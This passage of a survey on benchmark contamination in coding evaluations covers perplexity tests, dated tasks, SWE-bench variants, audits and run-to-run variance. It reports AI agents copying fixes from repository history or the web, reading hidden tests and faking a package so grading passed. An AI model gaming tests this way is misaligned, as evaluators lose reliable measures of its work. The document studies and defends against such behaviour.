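After one pass, which is closer to an accidental leak, the method is moderately accurate with probabilities and close to guessing without them.

Even these error rates are probably too low. Before the experiment, Li and colleagues removed every problem whose original version already had the lowest perplexity, to exclude problems the models might have seen before. But this also removed unseen problems that would have been wrongly flagged as seen, for example because the original names were more natural than the replacements. The clean half of the test therefore contained only problems that had already passed the same check.

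The method's results on public models suggest that false alarms are common. When Li and colleagues applied it to BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks that use many software libraries, it flagged 58% of the tasks for StarCoder2-3B and 92% for DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B. BigCodeBench came out in June 2024, after both models, so neither can have trained on the published benchmark. The high rates are more likely to come from unnatural wording in the variants than from leakage that text searches miss, which is Li and colleagues' explanation.

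#### Learning the signs of leakage

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Keep Evaluation Fair*, combine perplexity with other signs. Their method uses a "shadow model", a model that the researchers train themselves so that they know exactly what it has seen:

1. They fine-tune the shadow model on some of a benchmark's items and hold back an equal number.
2. They have it solve all of these items. For each one, they record the answer's perplexity, whether it passes the tests, and how closely it resembles the reference solution.
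3. They train a classifier to tell from these records which items the shadow model had seen.
4. They have the model under investigation solve the benchmark, and apply the classifier to its answers.

The method did well on four models with 1.3 to 3 billion parameters, which Zhao and colleagues had fine-tuned for ten epochs on part of each benchmark. With a shadow model of the same type as the target, the average area under the ROC curve was between 0.89 and 0.95 (guessing gives 0.5). With a different type, which is the realistic case for a commercial model, it fell to between 0.81 and 0.87. On StarCoder-3B, which they had first checked for earlier contamination, it was 0.73 even with a shadow model of the same type.

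They then tested the classifier on a real leak, using the 108 APPS problems that Zhou and colleagues had found in StarCoder's training data and 108 others. It detected 65% to 69% of the leaked problems with a precision of 59% to 64%, which means it also flagged roughly 40% of the other problems. The paper's reported Matthews coefficient of 0.41 to 0.47 is inconsistent with these figures, which on a balanced test would give about 0.3 at most.

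Zhao and colleagues point out that some of the supposed false alarms may be leaks that Zhou and colleagues missed. They also warn that their own fine-tuning probably left stronger traces than an accidental leak into pretraining would, and that the method may miss reworded solutions. The method also needs token probabilities, which some companies don't provide.

In practice, leaked items may be rare, so the base rate matters here as much as in vulnerability detection. If the 108 known leaks were the only ones among APPS's 10,000 problems, a classifier with a recall of 67% and a false-positive rate of 42% would find 72 of them and wrongly flag over 4,000 other problems, so fewer than 2% of the problems it flagged would be leaks.

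Such a classifier is also a poor way to estimate the leaked share of a whole benchmark. Researchers could subtract the expected false alarms from the total, but they would need to know the false-positive rate very precisely. If they assumed a rate of 42% and the true rate was 47%, they would conclude that 20% of a clean benchmark had leaked.

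## Comparing older tasks with new and private ones

A model can't have trained on a task written after its training ended. If it scores higher on tasks from before that date than on later ones, leakage is one possible reason. Outsiders can apply this comparison to commercial models because it doesn't require access to the model's training data or token probabilities. It also measures the model's score on the tasks, which a recitation test does not.

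### Contest problems with dates

Jain, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LiveCodeBench*, built the best-known test of this kind from programming contests. The contest date shows when each problem became public. They collected 511 problems from May 2023 to May 2024, almost all from the websites LeetCode and AtCoder, and proceeded as follows:

1. They had each model write ten answers to every problem and ran the answers against hidden tests, about 17 per problem.
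2. They grouped the problems by month and plotted pass@1 for each month.
3. They compared the months before and after the model's training cutoff, or its release date if the company hadn't published a cutoff.

DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter base model, which is dated to September 2023, solved about 60% of LeetCode problems from May 2023 and almost none from September. GPT-4o scored lower on problems from November 2023, its official cutoff. Codestral, another code model, solved 36.5% of problems up to January 2024 and 28.3% of later ones.

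With about 18 LeetCode problems a month, a monthly score can easily be 10 points off by chance. An error of that size can't explain the DeepSeek model's fall from 60% to nearly zero in September, but chance probably did lower the September score, because the model averaged about 16% on all problems from September onwards.

The drop was largely confined to LeetCode, while the models' scores on AtCoder problems stayed fairly steady. This suggests that DeepSeek's training data included LeetCode solutions in particular, unless LeetCode's problems had become harder that autumn.

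### Separating leakage from difficulty

A second model can help settle whether the new tasks are harder. Suppose a benchmark has old tasks from 2023 and new ones from 2025. Model A finished training in 2024, so it may have seen the old tasks. Model B finished training in 2022 and can't have seen either set.

| | Old tasks | New tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, trained after the old tasks appeared | 70% | 45% | −25 points |
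| Model B, trained before the old tasks appeared | 40% | 30% | −10 points |

Leakage can't explain B's loss of 10 points, so the new tasks must be harder for it. If they are equally hard for A, the other 15 points of A's loss come from leakage:

$$\text{leakage} = (A_{\text{old}} - A_{\text{new}}) - (B_{\text{old}} - B_{\text{new}})$$

The result depends on what "equally hard" means. B's score on the new tasks was three quarters of its score on the old ones. If the same ratio held for A without the leak, A would have scored 60% on the old tasks, and the leak would have added 10 points rather than 15. With 200 tasks in each set, the 15-point estimate also has a standard error of about 7 points, or somewhat less if both models tend to solve the same tasks.

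GPT-4 Turbo can serve as model B in LiveCodeBench. Its cutoff was April 2023, a month before the earliest problem, and Jain and colleagues found no drastic change in its scores over the months. LeetCode's problems therefore can't have become much harder that autumn, and leakage is the best explanation for DeepSeek's drop. Claude 3's scores didn't drop either, although its cutoff was August 2023 and it could have trained on the first few months of problems. A cutoff later than a problem's release therefore doesn't show that a model trained on the problem or gained from it.

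A leak can also go unnoticed when the new tasks are easier. *Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers* (2026) reports that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on compiler bugs fixed after the models' release than on earlier ones, and concludes that leakage has no substantial effect there. But the newer bugs included fewer medium and hard cases, and experts rejected every passing patch that the models had written with one of the two scaffolds, so the higher scores are weak evidence for or against leakage.

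### A steady supply of repository tasks

For issue fixing, the slowest part of adding tasks is making old versions of a project run. Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-rebench*, automated this work:

1. They downloaded about 450,000 pull requests linked to GitHub issues and kept roughly 153,400. Each of these had resolved one issue in a Python project and changed both code and tests.
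2. A language model read the project's installation files and wrote up to three sets of instructions for running it, correcting them when something failed. This worked for at least one task in 31% of the projects.
3. As in SWE-bench, a program ran the tests and discarded any task whose fix didn't make failing tests pass.
4. A model fine-tuned on the human reviews behind SWE-bench Verified rated each task's clarity, difficulty and tests.

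This produced 21,336 tasks from 3,468 projects, and the team chose 294 of them for the first leaderboard. The team runs every model five times with the same scaffold and marks any result that includes issues created before the model's release.

The automatic ratings are a poor substitute for human screening. The rating model's clarity labels were correct for 79% of validation examples, but 80% of those examples had the same label, so always giving that label would have been just as accurate.

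*SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar collection built at Microsoft, SWE-bench-Live. Its setup program installs only library versions that existed when the issue was open, because newer versions often break old code. The first release had 1,319 tasks from 93 projects, all based on issues from January 2024 or later.

Models score far lower on SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live than on SWE-bench Verified. DeepSeek-V3's March 2025 release solved 39.7% of Verified and 21.3% of SWE-rebench's tasks from March and April 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 43.2% of Verified and 19.25% of SWE-bench-Live with the same scaffold and settings. Both teams suggest that models may have overfitted to the older benchmark.

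Most of the gap could come from a difference in difficulty, though. The human screening that produced Verified had doubled GPT-4o's score, almost as large a ratio as the one between Claude's scores. The fixes in SWE-bench-Live are also larger, averaging 103 changed lines compared with 33 in SWE-bench. Claude solved 48% of the tasks whose fix changed fewer than five lines in one file, but under 10% of those whose fix changed more than a hundred lines.

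The dates within SWE-bench-Live support the same conclusion. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, so it could have trained on fixes from early 2024 but is very unlikely to have trained on those from early 2025. Yet Zhang and colleagues found no clear trend in scores from quarter to quarter. They found a higher score on new issues from projects that SWE-bench also uses (23.0%) than on those from other projects (18.9%), but the first group had only 216 tasks, so chance could explain the difference.

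Comparing two models, one of which could not have seen the tasks in training, would give better evidence, but no suitable second model exists for SWE-bench Verified. Language models from before SWE-bench solved almost none of its tasks, so their scores had almost no room to fall, and many of the fixes had already been public for years. SWE-rebench allows a smaller comparison because DeepSeek-V3 was first released in December 2024, before any of the issues in the table.

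| Model | Tasks from January 2025 | Tasks from March–April 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 release | 19.1% | 21.9% | +2.8 points |
| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 release | 21.7% | 21.3% | −0.4 points |
| GPT-4.1, April 2025 | 31.1% | 26.7% | −4.4 points |

With the December release as model B, the estimated leak is 3 points for the March release and 7 points for GPT-4.1. Each score comes from only about 110 tasks, so neither estimate is distinguishable from zero. Badertdinov and colleagues publish standard errors of around 1 point, but these cover only the variation between repeated runs, not the variation from the choice of tasks.

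Scores can vary widely between batches of new tasks. According to AI-Radar, a news site, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 51.7% of the 48 tasks in SWE-rebench's January 2026 batch, and GLM-5 solved 42.1%. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench* reports that Opus solved 65.3% of the 57 tasks in the February batch and GLM-5 solved 62.8%. These rises of about 14 and 21 points in a month are about as large as many of the gaps that people attribute to contamination. The February update also removed a limit of 80 steps per task, which may explain part of the rise.

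AI Productivity's *SWE-rebench February Results* reports that the top six models were 1.3 points apart on Verified but nearly six points apart on the February batch, and suggests that contamination had hidden real differences. But six points on 57 tasks is three or four tasks, which could easily be luck. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) has the same problem with the programming languages it adds. For example, GLM-4.7 scored 17% on 60 Go tasks, with a 95% confidence interval from 9% to 26%.

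Newer models' scores also seem to depend less on leaked tasks. Wu and colleagues recalculated scores on Verified without the tasks they considered contaminated. The difference was 42.5% for models from 2023 but only 5.2% for models from 2025. This fits the weighted-average formula, in which stronger models gain less from a leak. Gemini 3 Flash, which reproduced a gold patch in OpenAI's audit, still solved 57.6% of tasks in SWE-rebench's December 2025 results.

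### The rise and fall of SWE-bench Pro

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) used licences and secrecy, rather than task dates, to try to keep the tasks in *SWE-Bench Pro* out of training data. They built the benchmark at Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing models, and divided its 1,865 tasks into three parts.

| Split | Tasks | Source | What Scale AI published in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
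| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects | tasks and scores |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source projects | neither |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 private code bases bought from startups | scores only |

The open-source projects all use copyleft licences such as the GPL, which require anyone who distributes software built on the code to publish that software's source code under the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected companies to avoid training on such code. But anyone can still download it from GitHub, so the licence is only a deterrent. This also applies to the held-out split, where the tasks are secret but the fixes are in the projects' public history. Only the commercial split keeps the fixes private.

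The team also made the tasks harder and clearer than SWE-bench's. The fixes average 107 changed lines across four files, and no project supplies more than 100 tasks. People wrote out each task's requirements and named any functions the tests would call, so that the tests would not reject correct solutions.

Claude Sonnet 4 solved 42.7% of the public tasks and 9.1% of the commercial ones, while GPT-5 solved 41.8% and 15.7%. Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of commercial code. Leakage may also have contributed, but the two sets of tasks come from different projects, and the paper has no comparison model that would help separate the causes.

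In February 2026, OpenAI recommended the public split of SWE-bench Pro as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified. The Center for AI Safety also adopted the benchmark for its public dashboard, as it describes in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

OpenAI reports that scores on the public split rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some of that increase probably reflects a change in test conditions, because Deng and colleagues' own table already includes a score of 43.6% for a 2025 model. A reviewer quoted in the forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* also gave an early warning about the tasks. After checking the whole set, the reviewer judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, some because the tests required exact class names that a programmer could not have known.

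#### The audit of July 2026

On July 8, 2026, OpenAI published its own audit of the 731 public tasks. It worked in two stages:

1. An automatic filter read each task's instructions and tests, along with models' attempts to solve it, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken.
2. Two groups then reviewed the flagged tasks separately. In one, AI agents inspected the code and ran the tests several times, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five experienced software engineers reviewed each task and formed an opinion before they saw the filter's analysis.

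The first group judged 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) broken, and the engineers judged 249 (34.1%) broken. OpenAI's figure of about 30% lies between the two. The reviewers found tests that accepted only one implementation, instructions that left out requirements or pointed to the wrong behaviour, and tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass.

Nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true share could be higher. Weak tests would be especially easy to miss, since they don't make a model's attempt fail.

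The audit also casts doubt on the highest scores. A score of 80.3% means about 587 solved tasks, but the engineers counted only 482 sound ones, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken tasks. Weak tests were the main fault in about 69 of the broken tasks, which leaves at least 36 passes on tasks that should have been unfair to the model. The engineers may have been too strict, or the model may have guessed the missing requirements, remembered the fix or found the answer during the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro because some models copied fixes from the projects' commit histories.

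OpenAI withdrew its recommendation after less than five months. As Ganhotra notes, OpenAI didn't publish its verdict on each task, so outsiders can't recalculate old scores using only the sound tasks.

#### The repaired version

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes how Scale AI then repaired the benchmark. AI agents and 23 engineers reviewed the public split, repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, which left 642. Whenever an engineer rewrote unclear instructions, a colleague who hadn't seen the original fix had to solve the task from the new text alone. The number of changes is higher than OpenAI's estimate mainly because more than half of the repairs were to the grading software or the test environment, not the task itself.

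Flaws in the benchmark caused many of the earlier failures. One task asked for a list of installed Mac applications, and its hidden test required the name "Sample", although the instructions led models to answer "Sample.app". No model had solved the task in the earlier runs, but all five systems solved it once the instructions mentioned the ".app" ending.

On the repaired tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% and the weakest of the 11 systems scored 87.2%. The systems differ more on a subset of 51 hard tasks, where scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that the fixes are older than the models, so memorization remains possible. Because scores on the public split are so close to the maximum, they can hardly show whether a leading model is recalling its answers or working them out.

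### Private code and newly written tasks

A company's private code offers better protection from leakage than a licence does. *Introducing Real-SWE* (September 2026) describes ten tasks in production code that Specific Labs licensed from companies. In one, a model must repair an invoicing system so that each business charges the right tax, which involves a tax service and a separate ledger. Specific Labs ran each of eight models eight times on every task. The table compares some of the models' scores with their scores on the repaired SWE-bench Pro, where several used a different scaffold.

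| Model | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | Real-SWE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.1% | 38.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.9% | 33.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.9% | 31.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 16.2% |

These gaps of 60 to 80 points are not estimates of leakage, because Real-SWE's tasks have brief instructions and involve more systems at once. The ranking is also uncertain because there are only ten tasks, and running each one eight times doesn't make up for that. The standard error of each score could be as high as 15 points.

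New tasks can also come from public projects if people write them specially. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published *FrontierCode 2.0* on October 27, 2026. More than 20 open-source developers built its tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The grading covers whether a project could accept the code as well as whether the code passes tests.

Cognition deliberately made version 2.0 harder than version 1.1. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average, and a solution must meet more requirements to score at all. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% to 45.5%, and Kimi K3 from 44.2% to 17.7%. If someone applied the two-model comparison with Opus as the model that had never seen the old tasks, they would attribute 17 points of Kimi's loss to leakage, although greater difficulty could explain all of it. The comparison is most reliable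 when the two models have similar scores on the new tasks.

Outsiders can't check the tasks in either benchmark or in companies' internal tests. Ganhotra gives the example of "Expert-SWE", an internal benchmark on which OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5. Keeping tasks private prevents leaks, but it also hides faulty tasks. Independent reviewers could find the broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro because its public split was open to them. The commercial split could have just as many, and nobody outside Scale AI would know.

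### How long new tasks stay fresh

A task can enter the training data of new models within weeks of its publication, though it remains unseen by any model that finished training before it appeared. In LiveCodeBench, DeepSeek's scores began to fall only on problems from about the month of the model's release, so its training data probably included contest problems that were a month or two old. SWE-bench Pro, which appeared in September 2025, lasted longer. By April 2026, OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-5.5 included a note, quoted by Ganhotra, that laboratories had seen "evidence of memorization" on the benchmark's public tasks.

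Leakage may increase with a single model update. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examines Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of tasks that models solve by typing commands. While working on 63 tasks, Kimi K3 mentioned a requirement found only in the hidden tests on one task, and its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did so on nine. When asked to list the instructions, Kimi K3 mentioned such requirements on 6 of 66 tasks and Kimi K3.1 Pro on 34. Some of these may be good guesses. In one example, the model listed the range of notes for each voice in a four-part chorale, which it could have learned from any harmony textbook.

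Slightly changing old tasks takes less work than creating new ones. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also repeats an experiment with 89 coding tasks that had new requirements or different starting code. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's from 75.8% to 62.5%. The experiment didn't include a model that had never seen the original tasks, so it can't show how much of the drop came from memory and how much from the changed tasks being harder.

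A recent date also does not guarantee that a task is new to a model. Companies may continue to train a model after its official cutoff, so it is safer to compare the task's date with the model's release date, as SWE-rebench does. And a new problem may need the same algorithm as an old one, as Spiesberger and colleagues found for many contest problems.

There are always fewer of the newest tasks than of older ones. In spring 2026 the SWE-rebench team replaced its small monthly batches with one of 110 tasks from March to May, according to AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard*. For a model that solves 65% of the tasks, the larger batch cuts the standard error from about 6 percentage points to 4.5. But a model released in April could have trained on the March tasks, and leaving those out would make the sample small again.

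## Reviews of task files and agent logs that found answers within reach

Even a task newer than a model's training data can leak, because the model may come across the answer during the test. The issue text may state the fix, the repository may already contain it, or an agent (a model that runs commands and reads the results) may find it on the web. These leaks show up in the task files or in the log of the agent's actions. Evaluators can remove them by repairing the test environment, then rerun the same model to measure how much they affected its score. Contamination is harder to deal with, because evaluators can't do this with answers that a model learned in training.

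### Fixes stated in the issue

People who report a bug sometimes also explain how to fix it. In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) looked for such cases among the SWE-bench tasks that GPT-4 had solved with SWE-agent, an early scaffold. The public results listed 286 solved tasks, and test logs confirmed 251 of them. Three of the researchers compared each of the 251 patches with the gold patch and read the issue and the comments below it. In a master's thesis at York University, Aleithan (2025) classified the same patches again and separated stated fixes from hints.

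| Verdict on the patch | 2024 paper | 2025 thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Issue or comments stated the fix | 82 | 57 |
| Issue or comments gave a hint | not counted separately | 27 |
| Wrong, incomplete or misplaced fix that passed weak tests | 78 | 62 |
| No problem found | 91 | 105 |
| Resolution rate counting only the patches without a problem | 3.97% | 4.58% |

One of the hints included a Django issue about password-reset links staying valid after a user changed their email address. The issue included the name of the function that should take the address into account.

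Removing both kinds of problem cut the published resolution rate of 12.47% by roughly two thirds. A small part of that drop comes from the 35 tasks that the logs didn't confirm, since the remaining 251 solved tasks give a rate of 10.9%. These scores are now out of date. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 solved 93% to 95% of 391 tasks from SWE-bench Verified without web access, depending on the scaffold. But the issue texts haven't changed, and Verified has the same problem. The thesis found a stated fix or a hint in 43 of the 112 Verified tasks that SWE-agent had solved. OpenAI's reviewers had screened for vague issues and unfair tests, and an issue that explains the fix probably seemed clear to them.

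The corrected rates are based on the assumption that GPT-4 would have failed every leaked task without the leak. Aleithan tested this assumption on another system, AutoCodeRover with GPT-4o, which had solved 64 leaked tasks. After Aleithan deleted the fixes and hints from the issues, the system still solved 39 of the 64, including 11 of the 16 whose issues had stated a fix but given no separate hint. If the same share applied to SWE-agent, its corrected rate would be about 6.8% rather than 4.58%.

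Even the 25 tasks that AutoCodeRover no longer solved may overstate the effect of the leaks. Agents often fail tasks they solved before. The deleted text also sometimes included the expected behaviour, which a programmer would need to know. A second run with the original issues would have shown how many of the 25 failures were due to chance.

The review also covered only solved tasks, so it can't show whether the leaks made a difference. If a third of all SWE-bench issues contain a fix or a hint, a third of the solved ones would too, even if the leaks had no effect. The thesis used GPT-4 to classify the unread tasks and kept 707 of the 2,294 as free of leaks. This implies that 69% have a leak, twice the share that people found among the solved tasks. Leaks are unlikely to be rarer among solved tasks than unsolved ones, so GPT-4 probably counted weaker hints as leaks.

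Aleithan and colleagues also counted fixes that appeared only in the issue comments. They write that models receive these comments, but the standard task that Jimenez and colleagues designed supplies only the issue text and the repository, so a fix that appeared only in the comments probably didn't help SWE-agent.

People also disagree about what gives a solution away. Engineers who checked possible faults in SWE-bench Pro for Dan and colleagues rejected 26 claims that a task's instructions leaked the solution, more than for any other kind of fault.

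The verdicts on weak tests are uncertain too. Aleithan and colleagues count one Django patch as wrong because it reverses only the keys of a dictionary, while the gold patch reverses the whole dictionary. In Python, both operations return the keys in reverse order, so the patch may well have been right. Aleithan later had GPT-4 write extra tests for 31 of the patches that reviewers said had passed only because of weak tests. Only six patches failed any of the new tests, though these may also have been weak.

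### Later history left in the repository

In September 2025, SWE-bench's maintainers learned that its test environments exposed some answers. The repositories still contained commits made after the issue was reported, including the fix, and some agents had found and used them. Programmers often search a project's history for clues, but the fix is not yet there when they first work on a bug.

The maintainers had believed that their code hid the later commits. They estimated from a quick preliminary search that the fault had affected a tiny fraction of runs by a few agents, mostly with recent models. They had no automatic way to check old logs, so the real number is unknown. They then released new environments without the later commits.

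VentureBeat reported in May 2026 that Datacurve, the company behind the benchmark DeepSWE, had found SWE-bench Pro runs in which Claude read the answer from the repository history.

Repairs to the official environments don't fix copies that other teams have already downloaded. Jain notes in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (2026) that the copies used at Cursor, which makes a coding tool, predated the repair. *Maco-RL* (November 2026) describes a model that still took a Django fix from the repository's later history on SWE-bench. In other test environments, models copied the missing code from leftover build files or a second copy of the source code.

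Evaluators differ on how much commit history to remove. Cursor deletes all of it before the agent starts. *BeyondSWE* (2026) describes removing only the commits after the target commit, so that agents can still consult the earlier changes a developer would have. Deleting everything is simpler and less error-prone, but it makes the task less like real maintenance work.

### Published solutions on the web

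An agent with web access can find answers even when the environment has no faults, because the fixes for most repository tasks are public. Cursor had a model audit 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro without telling it which runs had passed. In 57% of the runs, Opus found the accepted fix or the repaired file on the web and reproduced it almost word for word. In another 9%, it took the fix from the repository history.

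Jain then reran several models in a sealed environment that had no old history and allowed web access only to sites that distribute software packages. The table includes results from SWE-bench Multilingual, which has similar tasks in several programming languages.

| Model | Benchmark | Open environment | Sealed environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | SWE-bench Pro | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | SWE-bench Pro | 74.7% | 54.0% |
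| Claude Opus 4.8 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 77.8% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 76.3% | 76.1% |

Sealing the environment reversed the order of the last three models. The gaps between them are small enough that chance may have contributed, but a leak that adds eight points to one model's score and almost none to another's can change a ranking. Cursor sells coding tools and recommends its own private benchmark, so it has an interest in criticising public ones. However, Cursor's own model, Composer, lost the most on SWE-bench Pro.

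The re-runs also show that agents often copy fixes they don't need. According to the audit, Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful runs on SWE-bench Pro. Those runs account for about 55 points of its 87.1% score, but the score fell by only 14 points when the environment was sealed. Dan and colleagues found that a leading model copied published solutions word for word on 351 tasks that it solved, and that it still solved 237 of them with GitHub blocked. Counting every copied solution as a failure would therefore underestimate these models considerably.

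Some of the lost points may have other causes, since a sealed environment also cuts off documentation that a programmer would be free to read, and results vary between runs. Dan and colleagues describe another repaired version of SWE-bench Pro, in which 186 of one model's passes became failures after the leaks were blocked and only 15 failures became passes. Chance alone should produce about as many changes in each direction, so it can explain only a small part of the loss.

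Several other teams found the same behaviour in 2026:

- Liu and Han had to discard early runs on SWE-bench Verified because DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the published fix in 71% of them.
- *DoGBench* (2026), a test of writing software documentation, reports that 31% of runs in an earlier version retrieved the original pull request, even though its builders had disguised the projects' identities. A further 6% copied from other agents' work on the same machine.
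- *GameLogicBench* (2026) compared open and sealed runs of five systems on tasks from game repositories. Four of the systems retrieved the original source code, and all four scored higher with the web open.

Benchmarks for repairing security flaws are open to the same problem. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) found that none of the benchmarks it surveyed blocks web access at the network level. SWE-bench lets whoever runs the agent decide whether to block web access, so two published scores on the same tasks may not be comparable.

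### Reading the logs

Many evaluators now block the web during the test. Epoch AI allows no network access and removes all repository history dated after the issue. Dan and colleagues let the agent connect only to the model that controls it. They also grade each patch in a fresh copy of the environment, because some agents that couldn't download a software package had made a fake one, and the original grading accepted it.

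Evaluators also read logs, because blocking known routes to an answer doesn't show what happened in earlier runs. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists signs of copying, such as downloading a finished patch, searching the web for the exact issue title or looking through the repository for later changes. None of these proves that the agent copied the answer. *FrogNano* (2026) describes a two-stage check of SWE-bench Verified runs, in which simple rules flag suspicious logs and a language model then reads them. The model's instructions warn that most flagged runs are false alarms.

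Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, made the largest such review, covering 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks. They worked as follows:

1. A program marked any use of repository history, outside websites or grading files. For repository history, it also compared what the agent had seen with what it submitted.
2. A language model read every log, including those without marks, and judged whether the agent had earned the pass.
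3. A second model argued against that verdict, and another model settled any disagreement.
4. They counted a confirmed violation only if the log showed how the agent had got around the task, that it had done so knowingly, and that this had affected the grade or was meant to.

Two of the researchers also labelled 39 runs by hand. They agreed on 31, and the automatic verdict matched theirs on all 31. This suggests that the automatic verdicts are reliable in clear cases, but it provides little evidence about the eight runs on which the researchers disagreed.

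On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 had confirmed violations on 24% of tasks, Claude Fable 5 on 73%, and Claude Fable 5.1 on 11%. For OpenAI's models, the share fell from 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol to zero for GPT-6 Astra. A task counted if any passing attempt broke the rules, so these are shares of tasks, not of runs. They cover only tasks that every model in the comparison had passed, between 36 and 104 of them.

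The newest models may be less likely to look for answers, or their test environments may have contained fewer answers to find. Luo and colleagues don't attribute the fall to better behaviour, because they didn't give all the models the same access to the web and to repository history.

Reviewers can see from a log that an agent opened the fix, but they can't always tell whether it needed or used it. A two-line patch may match the published one because there is only one sensible way to write it. Logs are even less helpful when the issue states the fix, since every agent reads the issue. Rerunning the model with the leak removed gives better evidence, although contamination from training data can still raise the new score.

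Repairs to a task should also be tested with new agent runs. Luo and colleagues blocked the route that one agent had used to reach protected material, and confirmed that repeating its commands no longer worked. But a copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere in the environment, and an agent read it in one of seven new attempts. After they removed the copy, no agent reached the material in the next few attempts. That is weak evidence that the repair worked, because if each run had a one-in-seven chance of finding another route, eight runs would all miss it about 29% of the time.

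## Evidence of choosing results after seeing test scores

A reviewer can see from a log what an agent did during one run, but not how many other runs the evaluators discarded. In software tasks, evaluators have at least eight opportunities to make selections based on test-set scores.

| Choice | Honest version |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) | Choose it on validation data, then run the test once |
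| Decision threshold | Set it on validation data |
| Prompt | Compare wordings on other tasks and fix one before the test |
| Few-shot examples (worked examples in the prompt) | Fix them in advance, or draw several sets at random and report the average |
| Agent scaffold | Develop it on other tasks, name it, and give every model in a comparison the same effort |
| Random seed (the number that starts a program's random choices) or run | Decide the number of runs in advance and report their average and spread |
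| Number of attempts | State it, and compare only scores with the same number |
| Benchmark | Name the benchmarks before running them and report every result |

Some of these choices, such as switching to a better scaffold, also improve the agent. The score is then too high only by the part of the gain that came from luck on those particular tasks. Choosing the best of several runs of the same agent doesn't improve it, so the whole gain is luck.

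### Identical runs with different scores

*An Extensive Study on Pre-trained Models for Program Understanding and Generation* (Zeng, Tan and colleagues, 2022) retested eight code models on CodeXGLUE. Each model was fine-tuned five times, because training starts from partly random settings and its results can vary between runs. None of the models' original papers clearly stated how many runs its scores came from.

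On BigCloneBench, CodeGPT outscored all the other models in one run and fell behind them in another. PLBART's paper had reported an F1 0.7 points above CodeBERT's, but PLBART's best and worst runs differed by 0.84 points. On Devign, PLBART's paper reported a higher accuracy for PLBART (63.2%) than for CodeBERT (62.1%), while Zeng and colleagues' averages were higher for CodeBERT (63.7%) than for PLBART (60.8%).

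This doesn't prove that PLBART's developers picked a lucky run, since Zeng and colleagues used CodeXGLUE's training settings, which may have suited PLBART poorly. If developers generally published their best runs, repeat experiments should usually score lower. Zeng and colleagues report an average difference of 1.37% from the original results, regardless of whether scores rose or fell. In the four comparisons they detail, two repeat scores were lower than the published ones and two were higher.

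Coding agents' scores also vary between runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports ten runs of each of 12 setups on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The setups combined three open models, two scaffolds and two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each token. The table shows five of the setups, at the temperatures the models' developers recommend.

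| Model | Scaffold | Average | Lowest run | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5% | 61.8% | 65.0% |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% | 32.2% | 37.0% |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4% | 28.8% | 32.4% |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 31.6% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9% | 21.4% | 26.4% |

The gap between the highest and lowest runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points across the 12 setups. Runs still varied at temperature 0, where the model should always pick the most likely token, because rounding and the way servers group requests cause small differences. In one Django task, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 were identical for 93 tokens before one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first went straight to one file and inserted its code in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and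 solved the task.

The typical standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points. By the best-of-*k* arithmetic, a team that published the best of ten such runs would overstate its score by about 2.3 points on average. Even the best of 1,000 runs would be only about 5 points too high. Publishing only the best run can therefore change the ranking of agents with similar scores, but it can't make a weak agent look strong.

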